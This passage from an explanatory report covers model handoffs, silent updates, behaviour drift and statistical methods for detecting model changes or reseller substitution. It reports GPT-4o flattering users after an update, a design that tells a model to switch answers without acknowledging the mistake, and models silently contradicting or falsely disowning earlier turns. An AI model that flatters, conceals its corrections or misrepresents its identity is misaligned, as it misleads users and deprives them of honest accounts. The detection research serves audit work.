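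| Silent contradiction | "No, the hotel needs seven days' notice." | Partly measured, mixed with open changes of mind |
| Open correction | "I told you 48 hours earlier, but I think it is seven days." | Measured only after a user's challenge; otherwise anecdotes |
| Denial of authorship | "I never said 48 hours." | Measured when someone asks about authorship; otherwise mostly anecdotes |

None of these studies counted how often each outcome occurs after a real handoff in a chat service. The closest substitute is another experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used questions of taste that a model always answered the same way. For example, if a model always preferred independent video games to blockbusters, they gave it an earlier turn arguing for blockbusters, then had the user ask for one final answer.

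Claude Opus 4.5 stayed with the inserted preference in about two thirds of these cases and went back to its usual one in the rest. When asked afterwards whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, it reported an insertion in only 9% of cases. In 28%, it had changed the answer but still identified the earlier turn as its own.

That 28% is the closest estimate of how often models silently contradict earlier answers, but it is too high because it includes answers in which the model openly reconsidered. Models may also change a stated taste more easily than a stated fact.

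Wang and colleagues also found that a writing style unlike their own mainly made models more likely to flag text as inserted, while an opposing preference mainly made them change the answer. A new model with its predecessor's tone but different beliefs about refund rules might therefore contradict the earlier answer without detecting that another model wrote it.

Some designers want the new model to contradict its predecessor without acknowledging it. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes the opening of an answer and another finishes it. If the opening goes in a dubious direction, the second model is told to change course with a short, natural-sounding transition and "Do NOT explain the mistake."

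A model can also openly correct an inherited answer while still treating it as its own. When Huang and colleagues filled the conversation history with unrelated text, GPT-5.2 once apologized that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although it had written none of them. They found this example while spot-checking, so it doesn't show how often models do this.

A disowned turn is an earlier answer that the current model denies having given or refuses to stand by. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the assistant boasted about committing fraud in the inserted text. Claude Opus 4.5 refused to continue and said the earlier responses were "not things I would actually say". Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 disowned inserted turns without being asked, and they rarely did so.

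When the researchers asked directly, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which the assistant had behaved badly. They had no comparable transcripts that Opus 4.5 had written, so they couldn't tell how much of this came from recognizing that the transcripts weren't its own and how much from refusing to admit to bad behavior. Opus 4.6 also disowned most of its own successful coding work, so a model's denial doesn't show that the model changed during the conversation.

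## How can behavior drift when the model's name stays the same?

The Lisbon user could see the same model name above turns 2 and 4 and still get answers from two different systems. Between the two turns, the provider may have retrained the model, pointed the name at another version, changed a setting or introduced a bug. Any of these can cause behavior drift, a measurable change over time in how a service answers the same inputs. If the provider doesn't tell users when it makes the change, the change is a silent update.

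### Two versions of GPT-4

In mid-2023, many GPT-4 users were convinced it was getting worse. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent the same prompts to OpenAI's March and June snapshots of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. The table gives the GPT-4 results from the revised version of their paper.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
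| Counting "happy" numbers in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with any added formatting removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Multi-step questions, answered through agent software | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Share of opinion-poll questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Share of sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |

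The prompts for both math tasks, one on primes and one on happy numbers, asked GPT-4 to think step by step. In March it did, and its answers about primes averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged four characters, the length of "[No]". GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved on both tasks, from 49.6% to 76.2% on primes and from 30.6% to 48.2% on happy numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

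Some of the differences could be chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on two tries. Chen and colleagues checked this by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion poll. Between runs of the same version, 2.8% of the answers changed for March and 7.0% for June, but 27% changed between the March and June versions.

Average scores can hide much of the drift. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to eight answers in every hundred could have gone from right to wrong while four went from wrong to right. A user who returns to an old conversation may encounter any of those changes.

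### Changed habits and lost ability

The math test in the first version of the study asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. GPT-4's score on that test fell by 95.2 percentage points. In *GPT-4 Isn’t 95.2% Worse Now*, tercmd thought it unfair to judge the whole model by that figure. In Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized the test itself, because a model that always said "yes" would have got full marks. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, both versions were equally bad at the task and only the guess had changed.

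Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the March version still scored much higher. Always answering "prime" would have scored 50% on the mixed test, so GPT-4 must have recognized many of the composites in March. The two results are compatible because the tests used different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. In March GPT-4 could recognize 16,450 as even, but that doesn't show it could identify a composite number whose smallest factor is 97.

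In the code test, the June GPT-4 model put formatting marks around its code. These look tidy in a chat window but stop the code from running if a program passes it on unedited. The first version of the study counted all such answers as failures, but with the marks removed, the June model solved more problems than the March model. Format also explains part of the large gain on multi-step questions, since the March model sometimes found the right answer but didn't write it in the form the agent software required.

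Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt) and its behavior (what it does with a given prompt). A model gets its capabilities from the long, expensive first stage of training. Companies then shape its behavior through fine-tuning, which is cheaper and which they repeat regularly. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capabilities, but concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results.

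That reading of the evidence is fair, but a user can only adjust her prompts if she knows that something has changed. A company that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have seen the code's success rate fall from 52% to 10%, even though its quality improved. In the Lisbon conversation, a version that tends to answer more briefly might leave out the advice to confirm the refund rule with the hotel, although it would give that advice if asked.

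It also makes "Did the model get better or worse?" a poor question. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Zou, who co-wrote the study, as saying it is very hard to answer in general. Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all, but objected to the missing release notes. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced* (2023), he said developers were building on a platform that changed "in completely undocumented and mysterious ways every few months".

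### New training: the flattering GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle. Over the weekend, users posted examples of ChatGPT praising bad ideas and endorsing whatever they told it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem on April 27, and the company began restoring the previous version the next day.

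OpenAI traced the fault to training in an explanation published in two parts, on April 29 and May 2. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened an existing one that kept flattery in check.

The tests before release had looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed this, and it released the update. An exam like those in the 2023 study wouldn't have detected the problem either, because a model can flatter its users and still solve math problems. Someone who asked GPT-4o about a business plan on April 23 and returned to the chat on April 26 could have received a much more enthusiastic opinion without giving any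 new facts.

OpenAI still retrains models under their old names, but it now publishes some before-and-after scores. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant: the original, a May update and a June update. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers rose from 83.9% to 85.2% and then to 96.7%. On difficult requests for gory content, it rose from 60.4% to 79.7% and then to 82.7%. On hateful content, it fell from 100% to 96.5% in June, which may be chance, since OpenAI warns that these scores vary somewhat between runs. These tests, too, use deliberately difficult cases.

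One name can refer to two sets of weights even on the same day. ChatGPT's ordinary chats use a different version of GPT-5.6 Sol from the one in Work and Codex, and the system card labels them "August" and "July" respectively. OpenAI announced the difference when it released the newer version, but a user who copies a question from an ordinary chat into Work may still think she is asking the same model twice.

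### Faults in serving: Claude in 2025

A model's behavior can also drift when nobody has retrained it. In August 2025 users began to complain about the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. It started on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

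Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, noted that the routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later turns tended to go there too. One user could therefore get poor answers for an afternoon while a colleague using the same model for similar work noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during that period had at least one message misrouted. The effect also depended on where people bought access, and on Google Cloud the bug affected fewer than four requests in a million.

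Another bug came from a faulty setting introduced on August 25. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Anthropic gives the example of a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. The bug could also put obvious errors into code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2. The remaining bug mainly affected Haiku 3.5. It could make the software that picks the next token on Google's TPU chips skip the most likely candidates.

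Users noticed the faults before Anthropic did. Anthropic said the first complaints were hard to tell apart from the normal variation in feedback, and it didn't start investigating until late August. Its own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. On September 9 Anthropic published *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page that gave the dates of two of the bugs and thanked users whose detailed reports had helped find them. The full report followed on September 17. Kellogg appreciated the detail but thought Anthropic owed its customers more.

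Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, mentions an earlier fault that summer, which affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. A dated snapshot would not have protected users from any of these faults, since the model name referred to the correct weights throughout.

Many users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to save computing power. The company issued an unusually broad denial: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Nothing in the public record contradicts that. But customers who got worse answers in the busiest week could not tell whether the cause was a bug or a deliberate change.

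### Changed settings: Claude Code in 2026

The next complaints were about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the three causes in detail, and this time two of them were deliberate decisions.

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, the model was only slightly less intelligent at medium effort and much faster. Users saw a message in the program explaining the change and could switch back. Most stayed on medium, and many of them soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7.

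On March 26 it tried to make old sessions cheaper to resume. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear Claude's earlier hidden reasoning once. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn and kept only the most recent block. Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Claude was in much the same position as a model that takes over a conversation from another model.

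The bug also emptied the cache at every turn, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast. Human and automated code reviews missed it, and two unrelated internal experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10. When it later had two of its own models review the faulty code along with the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

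On April 16 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line on April 20.

The three changes affected different people at different times, so from outside they looked like one vague decline. An outsider who tested the same models through Anthropic's API would have found nothing wrong, because all three changes were in the products built on top of it. Willison (2026) observed in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models were not to blame, but that two months of complaints had been about real problems.

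On April 14, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had responded to the complaints by pointing to the medium default and to "adaptive thinking", a feature from February that lets the model decide how much to reason. Anthropic explained all three changes nine days later.

GPT-5.6 brought OpenAI about twice as much traffic as its previous peak, according to IT之家's *OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol并放宽使用限额* (2026), a Chinese news report from July 13. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol more efficient to run and promised to pass the savings on to subscribers by raising their usage allowances about 10%. Such a change can leave answers as they were or trade a little quality for speed. The report gives figures for traffic and allowances but none for answer quality, so it can't support the suspicion that Sol was reasoning less.

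### Redirected names: DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek has repeatedly put new models behind existing API names. When it launched V4.1-Flash on September 10, 2026, DeepSeek (2026) retired V4-Flash and announced that requests to deepseek-v4-flash would temporarily go to the new model. Software that used the old name kept working without any action from its developers.

The new model has a different architecture and 552 billion weights, up from 284 billion. In DeepSeek's own tests, collected in Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), it scored 74.2 on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, up from 54.4 for the old model, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, fell from 37.8 to 36.8. On October 17 DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash, again without changing its name, and the knowledge score rose to 42.6. A program that called deepseek-v4-flash from early September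 to late October would have used three different models, only the first of which matched the name in its code.

DeepSeek emailed API users that from noon Beijing time on September 14, it would send every request for its larger model, deepseek-v4-pro, to V4.1-Flash and charge the lower Flash price. In the email, which lionkor (2026) posted on the forum Hacker News as *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, DeepSeek justified the change by saying that Flash had surpassed Pro "across all key metrics". DeepSeek's published scores don't fully support that claim, since Pro scored 42.7 on Humanity's Last Exam and Flash scored 36.8.

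The redirection never took effect. Yotta Labs reports that before the deadline, DeepSeek changed its documentation to say that V4 Pro would stay available at the same price. But DeepSeek had already changed the model behind that name once, on August 13, when it replaced the preview version with a finished release and told developers that "Model names remain unchanged". According to TechNode, the documentation identifies the current version as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, so developers can look up which version is running.

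Developers objected within the four days of notice. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), written before the reversal, reports objections from two of them, neither of whom argued that Flash was worse. One had validated a workflow on the old model and didn't want to start testing a new one in production. The other ran educational software and had to repeat a content-safety review after every upgrade, because each model followed the safety instructions a little differently.

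Instead of redirecting an old name, a provider can let it fail. Codersera's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's older names deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner led to V4-Flash for a period and would stop working on July 24. If the Lisbon travel app used a name that failed, it would go down until a programmer chose a replacement. If the name were redirected, the app would stay up, but a model that nobody at the travel company had tested would answer the question about refunds. The AI Downside considers redirection the gentler choice, and it is for a casual user, but a company that has to vouch for the answers may prefer the error message.

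### Complaints with no confirmed change

Many complaints that a model has "got dumber" are never traced to a confirmed cause. In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a paying user described problems that began around September 1, 2026.

According to a 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, GPT-5.6 Sol had been taking visibly longer on complex requests, then suddenly began answering like a quick fallback model. OpenAI's support staff confirmed an outage at that time and said it was over, but the user's problems continued.

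The user may have been right. ChatGPT could have switched the account to another model after the user reached a limit, or the new slider for thinking effort could have been set lower. Perhaps only the requests had changed. One user's report isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

A user can get several bad answers in a day by chance, even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model gives good answers 90% of the time and each user asks ten questions a day. On about 7% of days, a user will get three or more bad answers. Among a million users, that is about 70,000 people every day, and they are far more likely than the rest to post about it.

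People also change what they ask. Suppose the model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. A new user who gives it one hard task in ten will see it succeed 87% of the time. Once she trusts it enough to make four tasks in ten hard, that drops to 78%. To her, the model seems to have become worse just when she was relying on it most.

Fading novelty changes the user's judgment rather than the model itself. Willison attributed the complaints of 2023 to people no longer being amazed and starting to see the flaws. A new rival can have the same effect by raising expectations. AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* describes complaints about Opus 4.7 that continued after Anthropic removed the harmful line from the system prompt, including a May 12 post that compared it unfavorably with GPT-5.5. Its evidence is a handful of social media posts, which can show that some people were still unhappy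 but not that the model was still worse.

These complaints are harder to dismiss because companies don't always disclose changes immediately. The confirmed cases show that users can be right about a change long before anyone confirms it.

| Change | Took effect | Company explained it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | April 25, 2025 | April 29 | 4 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 9 | 35 days |
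| Stray characters in Claude's answers | August 25, 2025 | September 17 | 23 days |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | At launch, in the program | None |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | March 26, 2026 | April 23 | 28 days |
| Word limits in Claude Code | April 16, 2026 | April 23 | 7 days |
| V4-Flash name redirected to V4.1-Flash | September 10, 2026 | The same day | None |

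Both changes announced without delay were deliberate. The longest delays came from bugs, and a company can't announce a bug before finding it. Announcing every planned change would therefore have left Claude's users just as puzzled in August 2025.

This record should affect how much weight a user gives to her own bad day. In the example above, suppose a fault would cut the share of good answers from 90% to 80%. The probability of three or more bad answers out of ten would then rise from 7% to 32%, making such a day between four and five times as likely. If she had put the chance of a fault that day at 2%, the bad answers should raise her estimate to about 9%. If she had started at 10%, because she used Claude Code in the spring of 2026 and remembers what happened, it should rise to about 34%. Even then, bad luck is the more likely explanation. To be more certain, she would have to ask the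 same questions repeatedly and compare the answers with an earlier record, which is how outsiders test for a change.

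## Can an outsider tell that the model has changed?

The easiest evidence to get is the provider's label. API responses include a model name, and some apps show it with the answer. The label reveals a change of model only if whoever writes it is honest and well informed. The name stays the same during a silent update, and a reseller can put any name in the field.

The Lisbon user could also ask the assistant which model it is, but a model can't look up which weights the server has loaded. It answers from what it learned about itself in training or from a system prompt that gives its name, and either can be wrong.

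*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists cases in which GPT-4 called itself GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 over the API. When a user asked in Chinese, Google's Bard agreed that the Chinese company Baidu had developed it. Reasoning models are better at naming their model family. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four of them gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never the exact model. Knowing the family is little help in detecting a change in ChatGPT, where one OpenAI model normally hands off to another.

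Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, hid questions about the model's identity in stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, and followed up when a model avoided answering. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which the model claimed a wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82%. The share fell from 61% to 11% between neighboring versions of Kimi, and from 74% to 14% between neighboring versions of Qwen. A reseller can still mislead customers by writing a system prompt that tells a cheap model to give an expensive model's name, even if the model would otherwise reliably give the name it has learned.

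A model's habits are better evidence of its identity than the name it gives. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, recorded how 25 models usually answer multiple-choice questions with several reasonable answers. They could identify a model from its answers to ten such questions with a mean accuracy of 99%. For example, when they asked for a color of the rainbow 20 times, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always picked red and GPT-5.6 Luna always picked blue.

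### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor can test whether a model has changed by sending the same prompts at two different times and comparing the answers. Because a model's answers are partly random, the auditor has to check whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose an auditor asks a model ten times in March to name a color and gets "blue" nine times and "red" once. In April she gets "blue" three times and "red" seven times. She can check whether the model has changed with a permutation test, which means shuffling all 20 answers together and dealing them into two new groups of ten, many times over. If the model hasn't changed, the real grouping should look like any other. A gap as large as the real one turns up in only about 2% of the shuffles, which is fairly good evidence of a change.

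Most answers are longer than one word, and two long answers rarely match exactly even when they come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. From these counts they calculate a distance between set A and set B:

distance = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

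If two answers from the same set match at 20 positions on average, and two answers from different sets match at 15, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. If the sets come from the same model, the averages within each set and between the sets should be about equal, so the distance should be close to zero. This is a simple case of a kernel test, where the "kernel" is the rule for scoring similarity. For a model with public weights, the auditor can generate set A by running her own copy. For a closed model, she has to collect it from the same API at an earlier date.

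Gao and colleagues tested the method with 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue, and collected ten answers per prompt, or 250 requests for each set. When they added a watermark to a model's output or stored its weights at lower precision, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of runs. It almost always detected the replacement of one model with another, except between closely related models such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, where it succeeded 75% of the time.

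In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one of four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. No single test cost more than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from its version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

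### Tracking the probability of a single token

Such a test takes 250 requests, so few people would repeat it every hour. A text answer shows only which token the model picked, but some APIs also report log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the leading candidates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much cheaper test that uses these numbers.

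The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidates. The numbers vary slightly from one request to the next even when the model is the same. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic, as does the chip that handles it. The auditor therefore repeats the request, averages the values for each candidate token and calculates

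S = average over all candidates of |average log-probability before − average log-probability after|

If two candidates are at −0.50 and −1.20 before and −0.60 and −1.00 after, S is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. The auditor then shuffles the responses, as with the colors, to see how often chance alone gives a value that large.

Prompting a model with just the letter "x" can reveal a change that affects its answers about hotel refunds. Retraining typically alters weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts the output probabilities even for unrelated inputs.

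To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, some barely different from the original. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking, the new method, scored 0.915, and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while Model Equality Testing did so only when half the weights were deleted. No method was good at detecting LoRA, a form of retraining that uses little compute and changes the weights very little.

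They then checked 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly tests would produce over 400 false alarms per endpoint each year, so they flagged a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were in models with public weights, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

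Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The high threshold makes it unlikely that many of the 37 were noise, but without confirmation, nobody outside the companies knows what changed.

The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. It needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token request there but not on OpenAI's own API.

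### Finding prompts where two answers are tied

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for log-probabilities. Their method, B3IT, relies on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. When two tokens are far ahead of all the others, the probability of the leading one is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

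where d is its lead in the model's internal scores and T is the temperature. Suppose the two are exactly tied and an update then gives one of them a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody could detect without a huge number of samples. At 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. On an ordinary prompt, where one token already has a clear lead, the model gives the same answer before and after.

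The auditor therefore needs prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided:

1. She sends many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the API allows.
2. She keeps five that produced more than one answer. On most of the endpoints where the search worked, finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests.
3. She sends each of the five 50 times and records how often each answer appears.
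4. At every later check she sends each one three times and compares the answers with that record.

If two tokens are still equally likely, the model gives the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, so a repeat on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. If all five ties still hold, the chance of this happening on every prompt is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000, so a model that does this has very probably changed.

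| Method | What the API must provide | Requests per hour | Score on small changes | Cost of a year of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 25 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 1 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Text at very low temperature | 15 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The first two methods pool several hours of answers before comparing them. B3IT's score comes from a larger version of the test, with nine models, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two. On that version, Model Equality Testing scored 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year, with the temperature set to zero.

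Chauvin and colleagues found at least one tied prompt on 78% of 131 live endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, using an earlier selection, and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, which B3IT detected from a few one-word answers. On January 29 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many weights.

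The method works poorly if a model reasons before it answers and the API hides the reasoning, because the auditor can't see the first token. This happened with two Amazon endpoints in the search. Many models people now use for difficult questions reason before answering.

### What an alarm means

A detected change isn't necessarily harmful. Log-probability tracking can pick up a single step of retraining, which users probably wouldn't notice. On one endpoint it raised an alarm when the text of the candidate tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text. Repairing a broken server would also raise an alarm.

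Even a large statistical distance is only limited evidence of a difference in quality. Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a programming test and found that distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. In some pairs, both models failed nearly every problem but wrote different wrong code. The switch to Ministral may have given many people better answers while breaking software that depended on the old model's output format.

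A one-token test might also miss some harmful changes. Chauvin and colleagues mention that a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which would leave the first token unchanged. An alarm is therefore a reason to run a second test on the tasks that matter to the user, which for the Lisbon travel app would be a set of refund questions with known answers.

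### Testing resellers

A reseller's customer can compare the service with the official API on the same day. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs, which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. These services are often used in countries where the official API is unavailable. The study found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers.

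Researchers tested 24 endpoints from three of the reseller services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers with the known habits of many models, and three more gave answers unusually far from the official ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in a medical test through Google's API, but only about 37% through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues limit what they conclude from these tests. A lower score shows that the service behaves differently, but unstable servers could be the cause. A fingerprint that matches another model is evidence of substitution. Neither result shows that the reseller meant to deceive anyone, since it may have bought access from a supplier that made the switch. A pass applies only to the period of the test, because the reseller could change models the next day.

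Honest providers don't all run a model in the same way, which complicates these tests. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number or a color, 50 times each. They compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official API. The test distinguished all 240 pairings of 16 models, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents on the four models they priced. But instructions as minor as answering in lowercase made the test wrongly reject DeepSeek's genuine model in at least 99 of 100 audits.

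*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on obscure facts, intended to work despite such differences. Good models all get common facts right, and a model's answers about very obscure facts change each time. The test therefore uses questions in between, which a model answers consistently, sometimes with the same wrong number, while other models answer differently. It measures how often a reseller's answers agree with the official model's, whether or not they are correct.

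Fang and colleagues' method caught all 155 substitutions that would make commercial sense and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine model. They then varied the system prompt, the temperature and the background documents. Their method still made no mistakes in 90 trials, while Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30.

Whether a test should detect a new system prompt depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor who accuses a reseller of fraud needs a test that is unaffected by the prompt. But if the auditor wants to know whether the answers will stay the same, the test should detect the change, because a system prompt can change the advice a user gets as much as new weights can.

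Fang and colleagues also tested 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven for possible substitution, six of them sold as Claude models. One platform's Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the official answers on 47.9% of the questions, while the official model differed from its own earlier answers on 4.3%. On seven platforms that sold Opus at two prices, they flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. They treat a flag as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

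### When only some requests go elsewhere

A reseller can save money at less risk by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose it diverts 5% of them at random and the auditor can recognize every diverted reply. The chance of catching at least one in n requests is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which reaches 95% at 59 requests. If the reseller diverts only 1%, the auditor needs 299. If it diverts 5% but she can recognize only half of the diverted replies, she needs 119.

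Real replies are harder to classify. If 1% of an honest provider's replies also look suspicious, a batch of 59 has a 45% chance of containing at least one. The auditor can't accuse anyone over a single suspicious reply, so she has to count them and set a threshold.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test along these lines for models with public weights. The auditor runs the claimed model herself and calculates how improbable each reply is under that model, relative to what is typical of the model's own output. A higher temperature makes all the replies somewhat more improbable, so the method first adjusts for the average of the whole batch. It then counts the replies whose improbability is still more than three standard deviations above the level expected for the model. Mei and colleagues set the threshold at between five and eight such replies in 200, high enough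 to allow for 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running the model.

The table shows how often the test caught a service that claimed to offer Qwen3.8-27B, with ordinary requests and the provider's default settings.

| Substitute | 5% diverted, 200 requests | 10% diverted, 200 requests | 10% diverted, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
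| Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 19% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the substitute answers 5% of requests, it writes only about ten of 200 replies, so more than half of those have to stand out for the test to detect the change. Replies from another company's model usually stand out, but those from the previous version of the same model may not, and in the last row the test failed even at 400 requests. Many handoffs in chat services are between neighboring versions like these, so they are among the hardest to detect from the text.

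The test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest endpoints. On another endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt, it raised alarms in 79% to 99% of audits. Under the same conditions, Model Equality Testing never detected a 10% diversion, because it isn't sensitive enough when its threshold allows for every legitimate setup.

An auditor who knows how both models behave can also estimate the share of diverted requests. If the claimed model picks "blue" 90% of the time, the cheap one picks it 10% of the time and the reseller's service picks it 70% of the time, then about a quarter of the requests went to the cheap model. Miao and colleagues' method combines all five of their questions to make this estimate. In simulations with half the requests diverted, its typical error was about six percentage points with 250 requests and three with 1,000. Fang and colleagues'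 test, which uses obscure facts, is less suited to detecting small diversions. Even with two rounds of questions, it caught the reseller 95% of the time only when the diverted share reached a threshold between 15% and 55%, depending on the pair of models.

### Routers that react to the message

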